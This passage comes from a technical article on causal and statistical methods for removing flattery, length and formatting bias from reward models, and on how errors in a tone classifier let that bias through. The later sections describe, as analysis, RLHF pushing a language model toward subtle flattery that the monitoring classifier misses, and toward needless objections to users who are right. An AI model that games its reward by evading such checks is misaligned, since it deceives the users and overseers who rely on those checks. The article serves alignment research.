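Here $R^2_Z$ is the share of the variation in tone that the hidden cause explains. $R^2_Y$ is the share of the remaining variation in the score that the hidden cause explains after accounting for tone, and $r^{\perp Z}$ is the part of the score that tone does not predict. If the data include other variables, the analyst adjusts for them throughout. In the example, topic explains 36% of the variation in tone and 11% of the remaining variation in the score. The scale factor is 0.95, and the formula again gives 0.24.

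Cinelli and Hazlett also proposed a summary called the robustness value, the share that a hidden cause would have to explain of both tone and score to account for the whole estimate. It solves

$$\frac{RV^2}{1-RV} = \frac{R^2}{1-R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the score that tone appears to explain. That share is 6% in the example, so the robustness value is 22%. A hidden cause that explains less than 22% of both cannot account for the gap. Topic explains only 11% of the score but compensates by explaining 36% of the tone. In the most extreme scenario, where the hidden cause explains all the remaining variation in the score, it would still have to explain 6% of the variation in tone.

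Whether a robustness value of 22% is reassuring depends on what else might influence tone and score. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes the usual approach of comparing the hidden cause with recorded variables. If dropping the recorded prompt type barely moves the estimate, a hidden cause would have to be much stronger than prompt type to matter. But *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) warns that bias from recorded variables may not indicate bias from unrecorded ones. Low values are easier to interpret. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) found robustness values of about 1 to 2% in an analysis of how demand responds to price, and concluded that imperfectly measured income could plausibly overturn the result.

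### Sensitivity analysis for text

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, adapt these ideas to questions such as how humour in a text affects readers. They want the effect of the attribute alone, with everything else in the text distributed in the same way for both groups. An analyst has to represent "everything else" with a summary, such as a list of word categories or the numerical output of a language model. Whatever the summary misses then acts as a hidden cause. Their bound on the resulting bias comes from Chernozhukov and colleagues and doesn't require a linear model:

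$$|\text{bias}|^2 \le \sigma^2\,\nu^2\,C_Y^2\,C_D^2.$$

The first term, $\sigma^2$, is the average squared error in predicting the outcome from the attribute and the summary. The second, $\nu^2$, is the average squared weight needed to make the two groups comparable, and it grows when the summary almost determines the attribute. The analyst chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to represent how much the missing information would add to the prediction and to the weights. A richer summary usually reduces $\sigma^2$ but increases $\nu^2$ because it is more likely to reveal the attribute, which is the same overlap problem that arises with texts.

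Lin and colleagues define their robustness value as the size of the estimated effect divided by $\sigma\nu$. In tests on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, adding word categories to the summary brought the estimate closer to the truth and raised the robustness value. They also tested the method on real Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial had measured the true difference. Every 95% confidence interval contained both the trial result and zero.

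They then took one of the two summaries with the highest robustness values and removed categories such as exercise and healing. In a harsher test, they hid drug names and body weights in the posts. The lower bound on the estimated effect stayed above zero each time, and they call the estimate robust but noisy. This is only slightly reassuring, because sampling error alone could explain the effect. Their method also assumes that the text contains every common cause. Randomly assigning annotators to texts makes this assumption reasonable, but Reddit users may have received a particular drug for reasons they never mentioned.

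Nobody appears to have applied this kind of analysis to a reward model, although the method should suit one well because the score is computed from the text alone. A developer could use the score as the outcome and flattery as the attribute, then leave a recorded variable such as topic out of the summary to learn how much an omission of that size matters. The same analysis of annotators' choices would still need random assignment. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound of a similar form for independence tests in which a numerical representation replaces the text. That bound may suit a causal penalty even better, because the penalty also enforces an independence.

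### Recovering the genuine features

The method in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, by Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, trains a reward model only on the genuine features of a text, as mentioned earlier. Let $C$ stand for the genuine features, $V$ for the spurious ones, and $S$ for a recorded surrogate, such as whether a response contains a stock phrase. Their first theorem shows that $C$ can be recovered, up to a transformation that loses no information, under these conditions:

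- The text is $T = g(C, V)$ for an invertible function $g$, so the text determines all the features.
- $C$ is independent of $S$, while $V$ depends on it.
- Take any set $A$ of feature values that has nonzero measure and is not defined by $C$ alone. Then there are two values $s_1$ and $s_2$ with $P((C,V) \in A \mid s_1) \neq P((C,V) \in A \mid s_2)$.
- The learned model has the same structure and reproduces the joint distribution of texts and surrogate.

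The method assumes that $C$ and $S$ are independent, instead of assuming that there are no hidden confounders. It allows genuine features to influence spurious ones, and hidden causes to affect the spurious features alone. But if an unrecorded topic shapes both content and tone, the content depends on $S$, and the method treats it as spurious. It would also treat quality as spurious in the running example, where 95% of flattering responses are good compared with 20% of plain ones.

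The condition on sets is also stronger than it looks. Suppose the strength of flattery follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for responses marked plain and on 1 for those marked flattering. The probability that the strength lies between 0 and 1 is 34% in both groups, so the condition fails. A set with equal probability in every group always exists when the surrogate has finitely many values and the spurious features are continuous. The condition therefore cannot hold exactly with a two-valued surrogate, although Ng and colleagues write that two values are enough. In this example, a learned feature could measure how far the strength of flattery is from 0.5. It would be independent of $S$ but still change with the flattery, so independence does not guarantee invariance here, as with the causal penalty.

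The method trains a network that compresses each text into two groups of features and rebuilds the text from them. Training also penalises dependence between the genuine group and the surrogate. The table shows the lowest accuracy across test sets with planted correlations of different strengths.

| | Planted agreement phrase | Concepts in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |
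| Causal penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The improvements are substantial, but the theorem does not explain them, because the training data violate its independence condition. If prompts with correct and incorrect opinions are equally common, 80% of the training responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness therefore depends on the surrogate and would count as spurious under the theorem's definition.

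Another test on the shoe reviews also complicates the explanation. A reward model that used both groups of features had a worst-case accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary model. Leaving out the spurious group added only 0.05, so most of the gain came from the new representation. However, leaving it out did reduce average measured bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

Their second result needs no surrogate and relies on differences between labellers. Each labeller's rating is a weighted sum of some of the $n$ underlying features, plus independent noise. The genuine features can then be recovered if:

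- The distribution of a labeller's ratings determines its parameters.
- The data contain $n$ linearly independent combinations of feature values, and the possible labellers include $n$ with linearly independent weights.
- For any set of features that a labeller might use, and any nonzero vector $v$, the probability that the labeller's weights $w$ on those features satisfy $w \cdot v = 0$ is zero.
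- Every labeller uses all the genuine features, and no spurious feature is used by all of them.

The last condition rules out hidden confounding. If every labeller likes compliments, the method will treat flattery as genuine, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments cover only the version with a surrogate. Still, the result is a good reason to record who made each judgement and to recruit labellers with different tastes.

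### Splitting the representation without a surrogate

Yang and colleagues' reward model, CausalRM, converts a language model's representation of the prompt and response into two vectors, without using a surrogate or labeller identities. A causal vector of 128 numbers determines the score, and a non-causal vector of 512 numbers is meant to contain everything else. A decoder must rebuild the original representation from both, so information missing from one must be in the other. Training also limits how much information each vector carries. A small adversarial network is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal vector, and training changes that vector to make the prediction fail.

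On maths problems, this raised accuracy in choosing the preferred response from 67.9% to 70.1% on familiar data, and from 83.0% to 85.6% on other datasets. A language model trained with these scores solved 74.0% of the familiar problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. The scores also varied less with length. When Yang and colleagues grouped responses by length, the groups' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for a causal penalty aimed at length.

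They also edited only the final answer in 700 correct and 700 incorrect solutions. The score moved in the right direction in about 86% of cases, compared with about 64% for the ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that the score depends more on the answer.

It is less clear why the method would remove a spurious attribute. The adversarial training pushes anything that predicts preference out of the non-causal vector. If flattery predicts preference in the training data, this pushes flattery towards the causal vector and therefore into the score. The limit on the causal vector's information might counteract this, but removing that limit alone reduced accuracy on familiar data with the planted phrase by only 0.5 points, while removing both limits reduced it by 24.6 points.

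Yang and colleagues prove that the genuine features can be recovered, but their theorem needs data from several environments, such as different websites. The spurious features must vary between environments in the strong sense required by Ng and colleagues' condition on sets. The genuine features and how they determine the reward must stay the same. The causal vector must also be independent of the environment and contain everything that predicts the reward, and the genuine features must be the smallest set that does so.

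These assumptions replace "no hidden confounders", and they fail if one website attracts both warmer answers and easier questions. The training loss also has no term for environments, so it doesn't enforce the required independence, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained models have learned the genuine features.

### Rebuilding the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward responses that reflect what the prompt asked for. They collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a response. Features that the four responses share should help the decoder, while quirks of individual responses should average out. The squared prediction error, $s$, measures how poorly a response matches its prompt.

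The reward model's loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big).$$

Lu and colleagues show that the resulting score equals the ordinary reward model's score minus $k$ times the error. Using this score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8% for a model with 9 billion parameters, compared with 85.9% for *RRM*, the method that borrows responses from other prompts. With 2 billion parameters, *RRM* scored higher, at 75.5% to 74.5%.

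Under the same formula, if the error is independent of flattery, as intended, subtracting it leaves the ordinary model's flattery bonus unchanged. The bonus will decide fewer comparisons, but only because the score now has another large component. One of the paper's tests fits this explanation. Given long and short versions of the same answer, the ordinary reward model favoured one of the two lengths in about 75% of cases, while the new model did so in 52%, close to chance. A large added term unrelated to length could produce that result without removing the length bias.

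The decoder is also a weak guide to quality. It correctly told the original response from a longer or more sycophantic rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but did no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the error adds information missing from the preference labels. They also acknowledge that an answer can match the prompt closely and still be factually wrong.

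Lu and colleagues assume that spurious features are independent of the prompt and its intent, and that spurious features and intent contribute additively to the response's representation. This lets them avoid assuming that there are no hidden confounders. But if cooking questions attract warm answers, warmth helps to predict that the prompt was about cooking, so the decoder may treat warmth as part of the intent. Refusals are also a problem, because the correct answer to a harmful request departs from what the user asked for. Lu and colleagues switch off the correction for extreme cases, but accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one.

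### When users decide whether to give feedback

A different hidden cause arises when a company trains on clicks, copies and upvotes. Users decide whether to react, and those who do may not be typical. Hao Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, which shares only its name with Yang and colleagues' method, correct for this with weights. They estimate the chance $p_i$ that a user gives feedback on response $i$ and divide that response's loss by it:

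$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{O_i\,\ell_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $O_i$ is 1 if the user gave feedback and 0 otherwise. If only one in ten users reacts to answers about tax, each reaction counts ten times, which restores tax to its proper share of the data. The method also corrects for mistaken feedback, such as accidental clicks. Hao Wang and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, but these safety benchmarks do not measure dependence on a surface attribute. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* presents a related method that addresses a further problem, which is that a missing click may mean dislike or indifference.

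The weights work if, given the recorded variables, the decision to react is unrelated to the user's opinion. Suppose 1,000 flattering and 1,000 plain answers are equally good, and users like half of each. For plain answers, 10% of users react whether or not they like the answer. For flattering answers, 20% of satisfied users react but only 5% of dissatisfied users do, perhaps because it feels rude to criticise a friendly reply.

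| | Positive reactions | Negative reactions | Estimated chance of feedback | Positive, weighted | Negative, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 100 | 25 | 12.5% | 800 | 200 |
| Plain | 50 | 50 | 10% | 500 | 500 |

The weights correctly restore 1,000 answers of each tone. But flattering answers still appear to please 80% of users, because the estimated chance of feedback cannot depend on an opinion that nobody recorded. A reward model fitted to these data would give flattery a bonus of $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 points.

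Sensitivity analysis is useful here too. Within each tone,

$$\text{observed odds of liking} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{liked})}{P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{disliked})}.$$

The observed odds are 4 for flattering answers and 1 for plain ones. If satisfied users are between half and twice as likely to react as dissatisfied ones, the true odds lie between 2 and 8 for flattering answers and between 0.5 and 2 for plain ones. The ranges meet only at 2, so selective feedback of that strength could explain the whole difference only in the most extreme case. A developer can estimate the actual ratio by surveying a random sample of users, if most of them answer.

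## How errors in a tone, stance or format classifier let bias through

The calculations so far assumed that every response's tone was recorded correctly. But the tone is recorded by a text search, a word list, a trained classifier or another language model, all of which make mistakes. How much bias remains after the penalty depends partly on the number of mistakes, but mostly on whether the reward model scores the misclassified responses differently from others with the same tone.

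### How developers measure an attribute

An exact text search is enough to detect a planted attribute, such as the one phrase that Wang and colleagues used to plant, penalise and test for sycophancy. Natural flattery has no fixed wording, so the same search would miss nearly all of it.

Formatting is easier to detect, because a program can count the Markdown symbols that produce headers, bold text and lists. Arena, the voting website mentioned earlier, corrects its public ranking with such counts. The ordinary ranking fits a Bradley-Terry model in which each language model has a strength $\beta$. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms for the difference in style between the two answers:

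$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big).$$

Here $z$ contains the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists, and $\gamma$ contains their weights. The length term is the difference in length divided by the total length of both answers. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a style control for a rival ranking.

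Counting symbols produces predictable errors. A paragraph that runs "First... Second... Third..." has the structure of a list but none of the symbols, and a hyphen at the start of a line of code can count as a bullet point. A counter also misses any pattern it wasn't built to count. *From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and highly ranked reward models favour links and emojis as well as lists and bold text. Arena's first style control included neither links nor emojis, though a later version counts emojis.

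Rules that try to capture meaning do worse. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes rules for detecting when an AI agent's command failed. The rules flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors that piped commands hid. In October 2026 Arena replaced them with a language model judge. Even an accurate count may mean different things in different settings. Arena left style control out of its search ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

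Word lists have similar problems. In their discrimination experiment, Wang and colleagues used lists of words for age, gender and race to sort texts into the 60 bins mentioned earlier. The list for elderly people includes "senior", which also describes job titles, and "old", which appears in "six-year-old". "White" and "black" are colours as well as racial terms. The list for non-binary people includes "gay" and "lesbian", which refer to sexual orientation. No list contains personal names, so a text about someone called Wei Li has no recorded race unless it also uses a listed word.

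Their results give some idea of what this costs. One version of their test states a person's age, gender and race before asking for a decision, such as whether a patient should have priority for a transplant. The other states the age and gives a name that suggests gender and race. When the prompt stated everything, the average effect was small to begin with, and both penalties halved it from 0.018 to 0.009. The table shows the effects when gender and race came only from the name:

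| | Gender (from name) | Race (from name) | Age (stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |

The effect of age fell by about 80%, while the effect of race fell by 7% with the marginal penalty and 21% with the conditional one. One would expect this if the penalty corrected only for what the word lists could detect. But gender does not fit this explanation, since its effect fell by 61% with one penalty and rose by 46% with the other. The test also states ages as numbers, which the lists capture only through words like "old". Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the table is at most weak evidence that bias survived where the lists found no matches.

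### Classifiers and judges that read the text

Measuring tone and stance usually requires a model that reads the whole response. A classifier trained on labelled examples does best on the kinds of flattery its examples contain, and most research concerns the obvious kinds. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, sorted 70 papers by the behaviour they covered. Of these, 44 covered agreement with a user's factual or logical error, and 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Only one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for their work.

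More labels would not settle the matter, because experts disagree about the subtle cases. The 106 researchers surveyed by Ye and colleagues reliably recognised flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but were divided over softened feedback and avoided criticism. A classifier's error rate therefore depends on whose definition is used as ground truth. The choice of definition can also reverse a comparison between models. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures giving in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic in *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which measures excessive protection of the user's self-image.

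A language model judge can follow a written definition, so it needs no training examples. Arena's *Sentiment Control* uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The instructions describe the top category as "extremely enthusiastic, excited, highly encouraging, very cheerful". A developer who used this scale to detect flattery would miss calm flattery. For example, "Few specialists would have noticed this" is a strong compliment, but a judge with these instructions could reasonably call it neutral. The judge would also label a cheerful recipe as positive, even if it praised nobody.

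Anthropic's own classifier comes closer to the usual meaning of sycophancy. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic says it looked at whether its model Claude pushes back, keeps its position when challenged, speaks frankly and gives praise in proportion to the merit of an idea. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude may well flatter more on these subjects, but part of the difference could come from the classifier, because it is harder to say how much pushback a spiritual belief deserves.

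Judging whether praise is proportionate requires judging the work being praised. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) reports that language model judges prioritize style over factual accuracy and safety. Such a judge may overrate a polished essay with a false argument and label praise for it as proportionate. A reward model built on a similar language model could overrate the same essay, and the judge's errors would then be correlated with the reward model's scores.

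### Errors that have nothing to do with the score

A few tone labels flipped at random are the clearest example of harmless error. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) analyses this case for classifiers that should treat two groups equally when the group labels are unreliable. The argument carries over to a reward model.

Let $a$ be the share of flagged responses that are really plain, and $b$ the share of unflagged responses that really flatter. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average scores of all flattering and all plain responses. If errors are unrelated to the score, the flattering responses that the classifier misses also average $\mu_1$, and the plain ones that it wrongly flags average $\mu_0$. Then

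$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{flagged}] = (1-a)\,\mu_1 + a\,\mu_0,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{unflagged}] = b\,\mu_1 + (1-b)\,\mu_0,$$

and subtracting gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-a-b)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If $a + b$ is less than 1, a measured gap of exactly zero means the true gap is also zero. (If $a + b$ equals 1, the flag contains no information about tone.) But training rarely brings a gap to exactly zero, and if the developer tolerates a nonzero measured gap, the true gap is larger.

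The shares $a$ and $b$ depend on both the classifier and how common flattery is. Suppose that in the running example, which has 3,800 good and 200 bad flattering responses, a classifier catches 75% of flattering responses and wrongly flags 10% of plain ones. The last column shows the true gap when the measured gap is 0.1.

| | Flagged but plain ($a$) | Unflagged but flattering ($b$) | $1-a-b$ | True gap |
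|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 17% | 16% | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Good responses | 4% | 47% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Bad responses | 76% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Only 4% of the bad responses contain flattery, so false alarms outnumber correct detections among them by more than three to one. Annotators in the example always choose the good response, so the last two rows are the comparisons that the conditional penalty uses. With the same classifier, the conditional penalty therefore misses much more bias than the marginal one does.

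Each measured distribution is a mixture of the two true ones, so the factor $1-a-b$ applies to whole distributions as well as averages. MMD shrinks by the same factor. Wang and colleagues penalize the squared MMD, which shrinks by the factor squared, to about 5% of its true size for the bad responses. A noisy classifier in effect reduces the weight $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ can compensate, but it also amplifies the estimate's random variation, which is already large. Lamy and colleagues note that noisier records require more data for the same guarantee.

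This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the score. That is true when a developer deliberately adds random noise, as Lamy and colleagues suggest for protecting privacy, and nearly true when an annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button. A tone classifier's errors may be related to the score because the classifier reads the same text as the reward model. A feature that makes a compliment hard to detect may also change its score. The formula also applies to only two groups. With several bins, each measured bin can mix responses from many true bins, and no single factor relates the measured gaps to the true gaps.

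### When the classifier misses the flattery that scores highest

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 equally good responses, 4,000 are flattering and 6,000 are plain. An unbiased reward model would give them all the same score. The classifier flags the 3,000 responses that flatter overtly, misses the 1,000 that flatter subtly, and never flags a plain one. It looks like a good classifier, with 100% precision and 75% recall.

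Now suppose the reward model scores the responses like this:

| | Responses | Flagged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 3,000 | Yes | 1/7 |
| Subtle flattery | 1,000 | No | 1 |
| Plain | 6,000 | No | 0 |

The flagged responses average 1/7. The unflagged ones have 1,000 points between 7,000 responses, which is also 1/7. The measured gap is zero, but the true average for flattering responses is

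$$\frac{3{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{7} + 1{,}000 \times 1}{4{,}000} = 0.357,$$

and plain responses average 0. Lamy and colleagues' formula would give a true gap of zero here, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1/7$. It fails because the missed responses score 1 while the detected ones average 1/7.

Training could easily end up at scores like these. Suppose the reward model starts by scoring every flattering response 1 and every plain one 0, so the flagged average is 1 and the unflagged average is 1/7. Lowering the scores of overt flattery reduces this gap, but lowering the scores of subtle flattery would widen it, because subtle flattery is part of the unflagged group. Until the gap closes, the penalty discourages removing the bonus for subtle flattery, and so does the preference loss if annotators enjoy compliments.

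Comparing whole distributions instead of averages doesn't help. If one seventh of the responses in each group, overt and unflagged, score 1 and the rest score 0, the two distributions are identical. MMD is then zero whatever family of functions it uses, but the true gap is still 0.357. A conditional penalty would also miss this gap if preferred and rejected responses both had this pattern.

The language model trained on these scores then moves towards the flattery that the classifier cannot detect. RLHF usually maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model starts with the mix of responses above and $\beta$ is 0.5, the shares change as follows:

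| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 30% | 30% |
| Subtle flattery | 10% | 39% |
| Plain | 60% | 31% |

Flattery rises from 40% of responses to 69%, but neither the penalty nor monitoring with the same classifier would reveal the increase. The classifier would flag 30% of responses at any value of $\beta$, because flagged and unflagged responses have the same distribution of scores.

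### How much bias a classifier can hide

The example is a worst case. A theorem in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Serena Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) limits how unequally a model can treat the true groups when it treats the recorded groups equally. Here, if scores lie within a range of one point and the flagged group's average equals the overall average, the true group's average can differ from the overall average by at most the total variation distance between the responses in the true group and those in the flagged group. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

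In the example, all flagged responses flatter overtly, while a quarter of the truly flattering responses flatter subtly and the rest overtly. The probability of subtle flattery therefore differs by 0.25 between the two groups. No event has a larger difference, so the bound is 0.25. Flattering responses average 0.357 and all responses average 0.143, so the actual excess is 0.214.

The excess would reach 0.25 only if subtle flattery scored 1 and overt flattery scored 0. The flagged average would then be 0 and the unflagged average at least 1/7, a difference the penalty would detect. The bound is exact for plain responses. They average 1/7 (about 0.143) less than all responses together, and the distance between plain and unflagged responses is also 1/7.

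Serena Wang and colleagues also give a shortcut, which replaces the distance with the share of a group that the classifier gets wrong. The shortcut requires the classifier to flag as many responses as really have the attribute, but here it flags 30% when 40% flatter. The classifier never mislabels a plain response, so the shortcut would set the bound for plain responses at 0, even though their average is off by 0.143.

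The bound is less reassuring for reward models than for classifiers, because reward model scores have no fixed range. If scores span ten points, a classifier that misses a quarter of the flattery could leave flattering responses up to 2.5 points above the overall average. In the running example, a reward model with access only to tone would learn a bonus of 4.3 points, so a gap of 2.5 points is not implausible.

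Ordinary cases are usually milder. *Proxy Fairness* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2018) tested whether correcting a classifier for one grouping also corrects it for another. One classifier was meant to recommend small, medium and large local businesses in the right proportions. Correcting for the number of user-uploaded photos, which is related to business size, reduced the average error from 9.3 to 6.6 percentage points. Correcting for size itself reduced it to 0.3.

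In a census dataset, Gupta and colleagues found that correcting for gender reduced the error between racial groups from 3.7 to 2.2 points. But when they compared only people with the same true outcome, as the conditional penalty compares only responses with the same label, correcting for either gender or race barely reduced the error for the other. They also show that a poor enough proxy can make both fairness and accuracy worse than no correction. A developer should therefore expect a rough tone classifier to remove some of the bias, but should not assume that the remainder is small.

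Those experiments also leave out the later optimisation. A business cannot easily change its size to suit the classifier, but RLHF trains a language model to produce more of whatever scores well. A small gap on the original responses can matter much more once the model has learned to produce the kind of response that the classifier misses.

### When the classifier flags good answers

A classifier can also flag too much. A stance classifier that detects agreement with the user will flag justified agreement along with the sycophantic kind. Suppose users state an opinion in 10,000 prompts and are right in 8,000 of them:

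| | Response agrees | Response disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 7,200 | 800 |
| User is wrong | 600 | 1,400 |

A response is correct if it agrees with a user who is right or disagrees with one who is wrong. 92% of the agreeing responses are correct, compared with 64% of the disagreeing ones. An ideal reward model that scores correct responses 1 and incorrect ones 0 therefore has a measured gap of 0.29 between agreeing and disagreeing responses, and a marginal penalty pushes it to deduct that much for agreement. The classifier identifies agreement correctly, but it is a mistake to treat all agreement as sycophancy.

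After such a deduction, confirming a correct claim earns 0.71 points. If the language model adds a needless objection and the classifier no longer detects agreement, the same correct answer earns 1 point. Training would then teach the model to quibble with users who are right.

A stricter definition of sycophancy can exclude agreement with a user who has a good argument, but overlap then fails. Ye and colleagues describe one by Atwell and colleagues, who count a model as sycophantic only if it moves further towards the user's position than a rational reasoner would on the same evidence. Every sycophantic response then has something wrong with it, so hardly any response is both good and sycophantic. A reward model should also give unjustified agreement a lower score, and a penalty that evened out the scores would prevent it from doing so.

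Keeping agreement as the attribute and holding correctness fixed works better. The developer compares the 7,200 correct agreeing responses with the 1,400 correct disagreeing ones, and the 600 incorrect agreeing responses with the 800 incorrect disagreeing ones. All four groups contain responses, so both comparisons are possible. An ideal reward model has no score gap in either comparison, and a bonus for agreement would appear as a gap in both. As with flattery, the record of correctness must come from a source other than the preference label.

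Tone and length can reflect quality in the same way. Arena found that responses with a very negative tone beat neutral ones in 54% of votes and beat merely negative ones in 65%. It attributes this to prompts such as "Roast me", where a harsh reply does what the user asked. A penalty on harshness would lower the scores of those replies even though they followed instructions. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Arena acknowledges that positive sentiment may go with better answers. Li and colleagues have the same concern about length, since an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better.

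### When the measure of quality is noisy

Controlling for quality works only as well as quality is measured. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a simulation of length bias. A hidden factor $U$, described as user engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content $C$ and its length $L$. Human preference depends only on content, through $Y = 2C + \varepsilon$. The reward model receives length and a noisy measurement of content, $\hat{C} = C + \delta$. A linear regression of preference on these two gave length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero. Each unit of padding would therefore raise a response's reward by about 0.53 points.

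Fokoué attributes the false weight to the common cause, but the noise is just as necessary. To see this, let $C = U + e_1$ and $L = U + e_2$, where $U$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent with variance 1, and let the noise $\delta$ have variance $s^2$. The regression weights are then

$$w_{\hat{C}} = \frac{6}{3+2s^2}, \qquad w_L = \frac{2s^2}{3+2s^2}.$$

Without noise, content gets its true weight of 2 and length gets 0, even though the common cause is still present. With $s^2 = 1$, content gets 1.2 and length gets 0.4. Length gets this weight because it contains information about $U$, and therefore about the part of the content that $\hat{C}$ misses.

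Fokoué proposes double machine learning as a remedy. This method removes from two variables everything that a third one predicts, then regresses what is left of one on what is left of the other. The simulation removes the influence of length from measured content and from preference, and Fokoué reports that length then correctly has a weight of about zero. This conclusion does not follow, because the procedure does not estimate a weight for length. It yields the weight of content in the original regression, as the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem shows, and that weight is 1.2 in the example above. Estimating the weight of length would mean removing the influence of measured content from length and from preference, and the answer would again be 0.4.

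The weight of zero must therefore come from leaving length out of the reward. Padding does not change a reward of $1.2\,\hat{C}$, or any other reward based on $\hat{C}$ alone, unless it raises $\hat{C}$ itself. An automatic measure of content quality may well rise with length. If the reward used $\hat{C}$ with the influence of length removed, it would equal $1.2\,(\hat{C} - L/2)$, and each unit of length would lower the reward by 0.6 points, creating a bias against long answers.

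The same problem affects Arena's style control. Its regression includes a strength for each language model but no measure of each answer's quality. If a model's longer answers tend to be its better ones, the weight on length includes some of that quality, and the correction lowers the scores of models that write long answers too much. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational for this reason and plan randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

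## Measuring the classifier's error and correcting for it

The previous section's examples assumed that someone knew which responses the classifier had mislabelled, but a developer can find this out only by having people label a sample of responses. About a thousand hand labels are enough to estimate how much flattery the classifier misses and whether the missed flattery scores differently from the flattery it catches. The choice of correction depends mostly on whether the scores differ.

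### Labelling a sample by hand

Annotators first need a written definition. For flattery, it might be "praise of the user or their work that goes beyond what the work deserves", with examples of borderline cases such as routine thanks. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) describes a workflow in which people and a language model label text from the same written instructions. The developer compares the two sets of labels on part of a hand-labelled sample, revises the instructions, and keeps the rest of the sample for a final test. The model and prompt should stay fixed after that test. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) warns that the choice of model and prompt affects the labels and can introduce both systematic and random errors into later analysis.

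Two people should label each response independently, without access to the classifier's output or the reward score. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when the attribute is rare. If a seventh of the responses flatter, two annotators who each marked a random seventh would still agree on 76% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

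$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Agreement on 90% of these responses gives a kappa of only 0.59. A low value often means that the definition is too vague.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 equally good responses. The classifier flags the 3,000 that flatter overtly, misses the 1,000 that flatter subtly, and never flags a plain one. A check of the flagged responses alone would find no mistakes, so the developer draws 500 flagged and 500 unflagged responses at random. About 71 of the unflagged ones turn out to be flattering. The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

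$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.143 \times 0.857}{500}} \approx 0.031,$$

so the developer knows the missed share to about 3 points either way. Across all 7,000 unflagged responses, this means between 785 and 1,215 missed cases. The classifier therefore catches between 71% and 79% of the flattery.

Annotators' own mistakes matter most in the unflagged sample, where the large majority of responses are plain. If annotators mislabel 5% of the flattering responses and 5% of the plain ones, they will mark about 89 of the 500 as flattering instead of the correct 71. It is worth having a third person settle disagreements.

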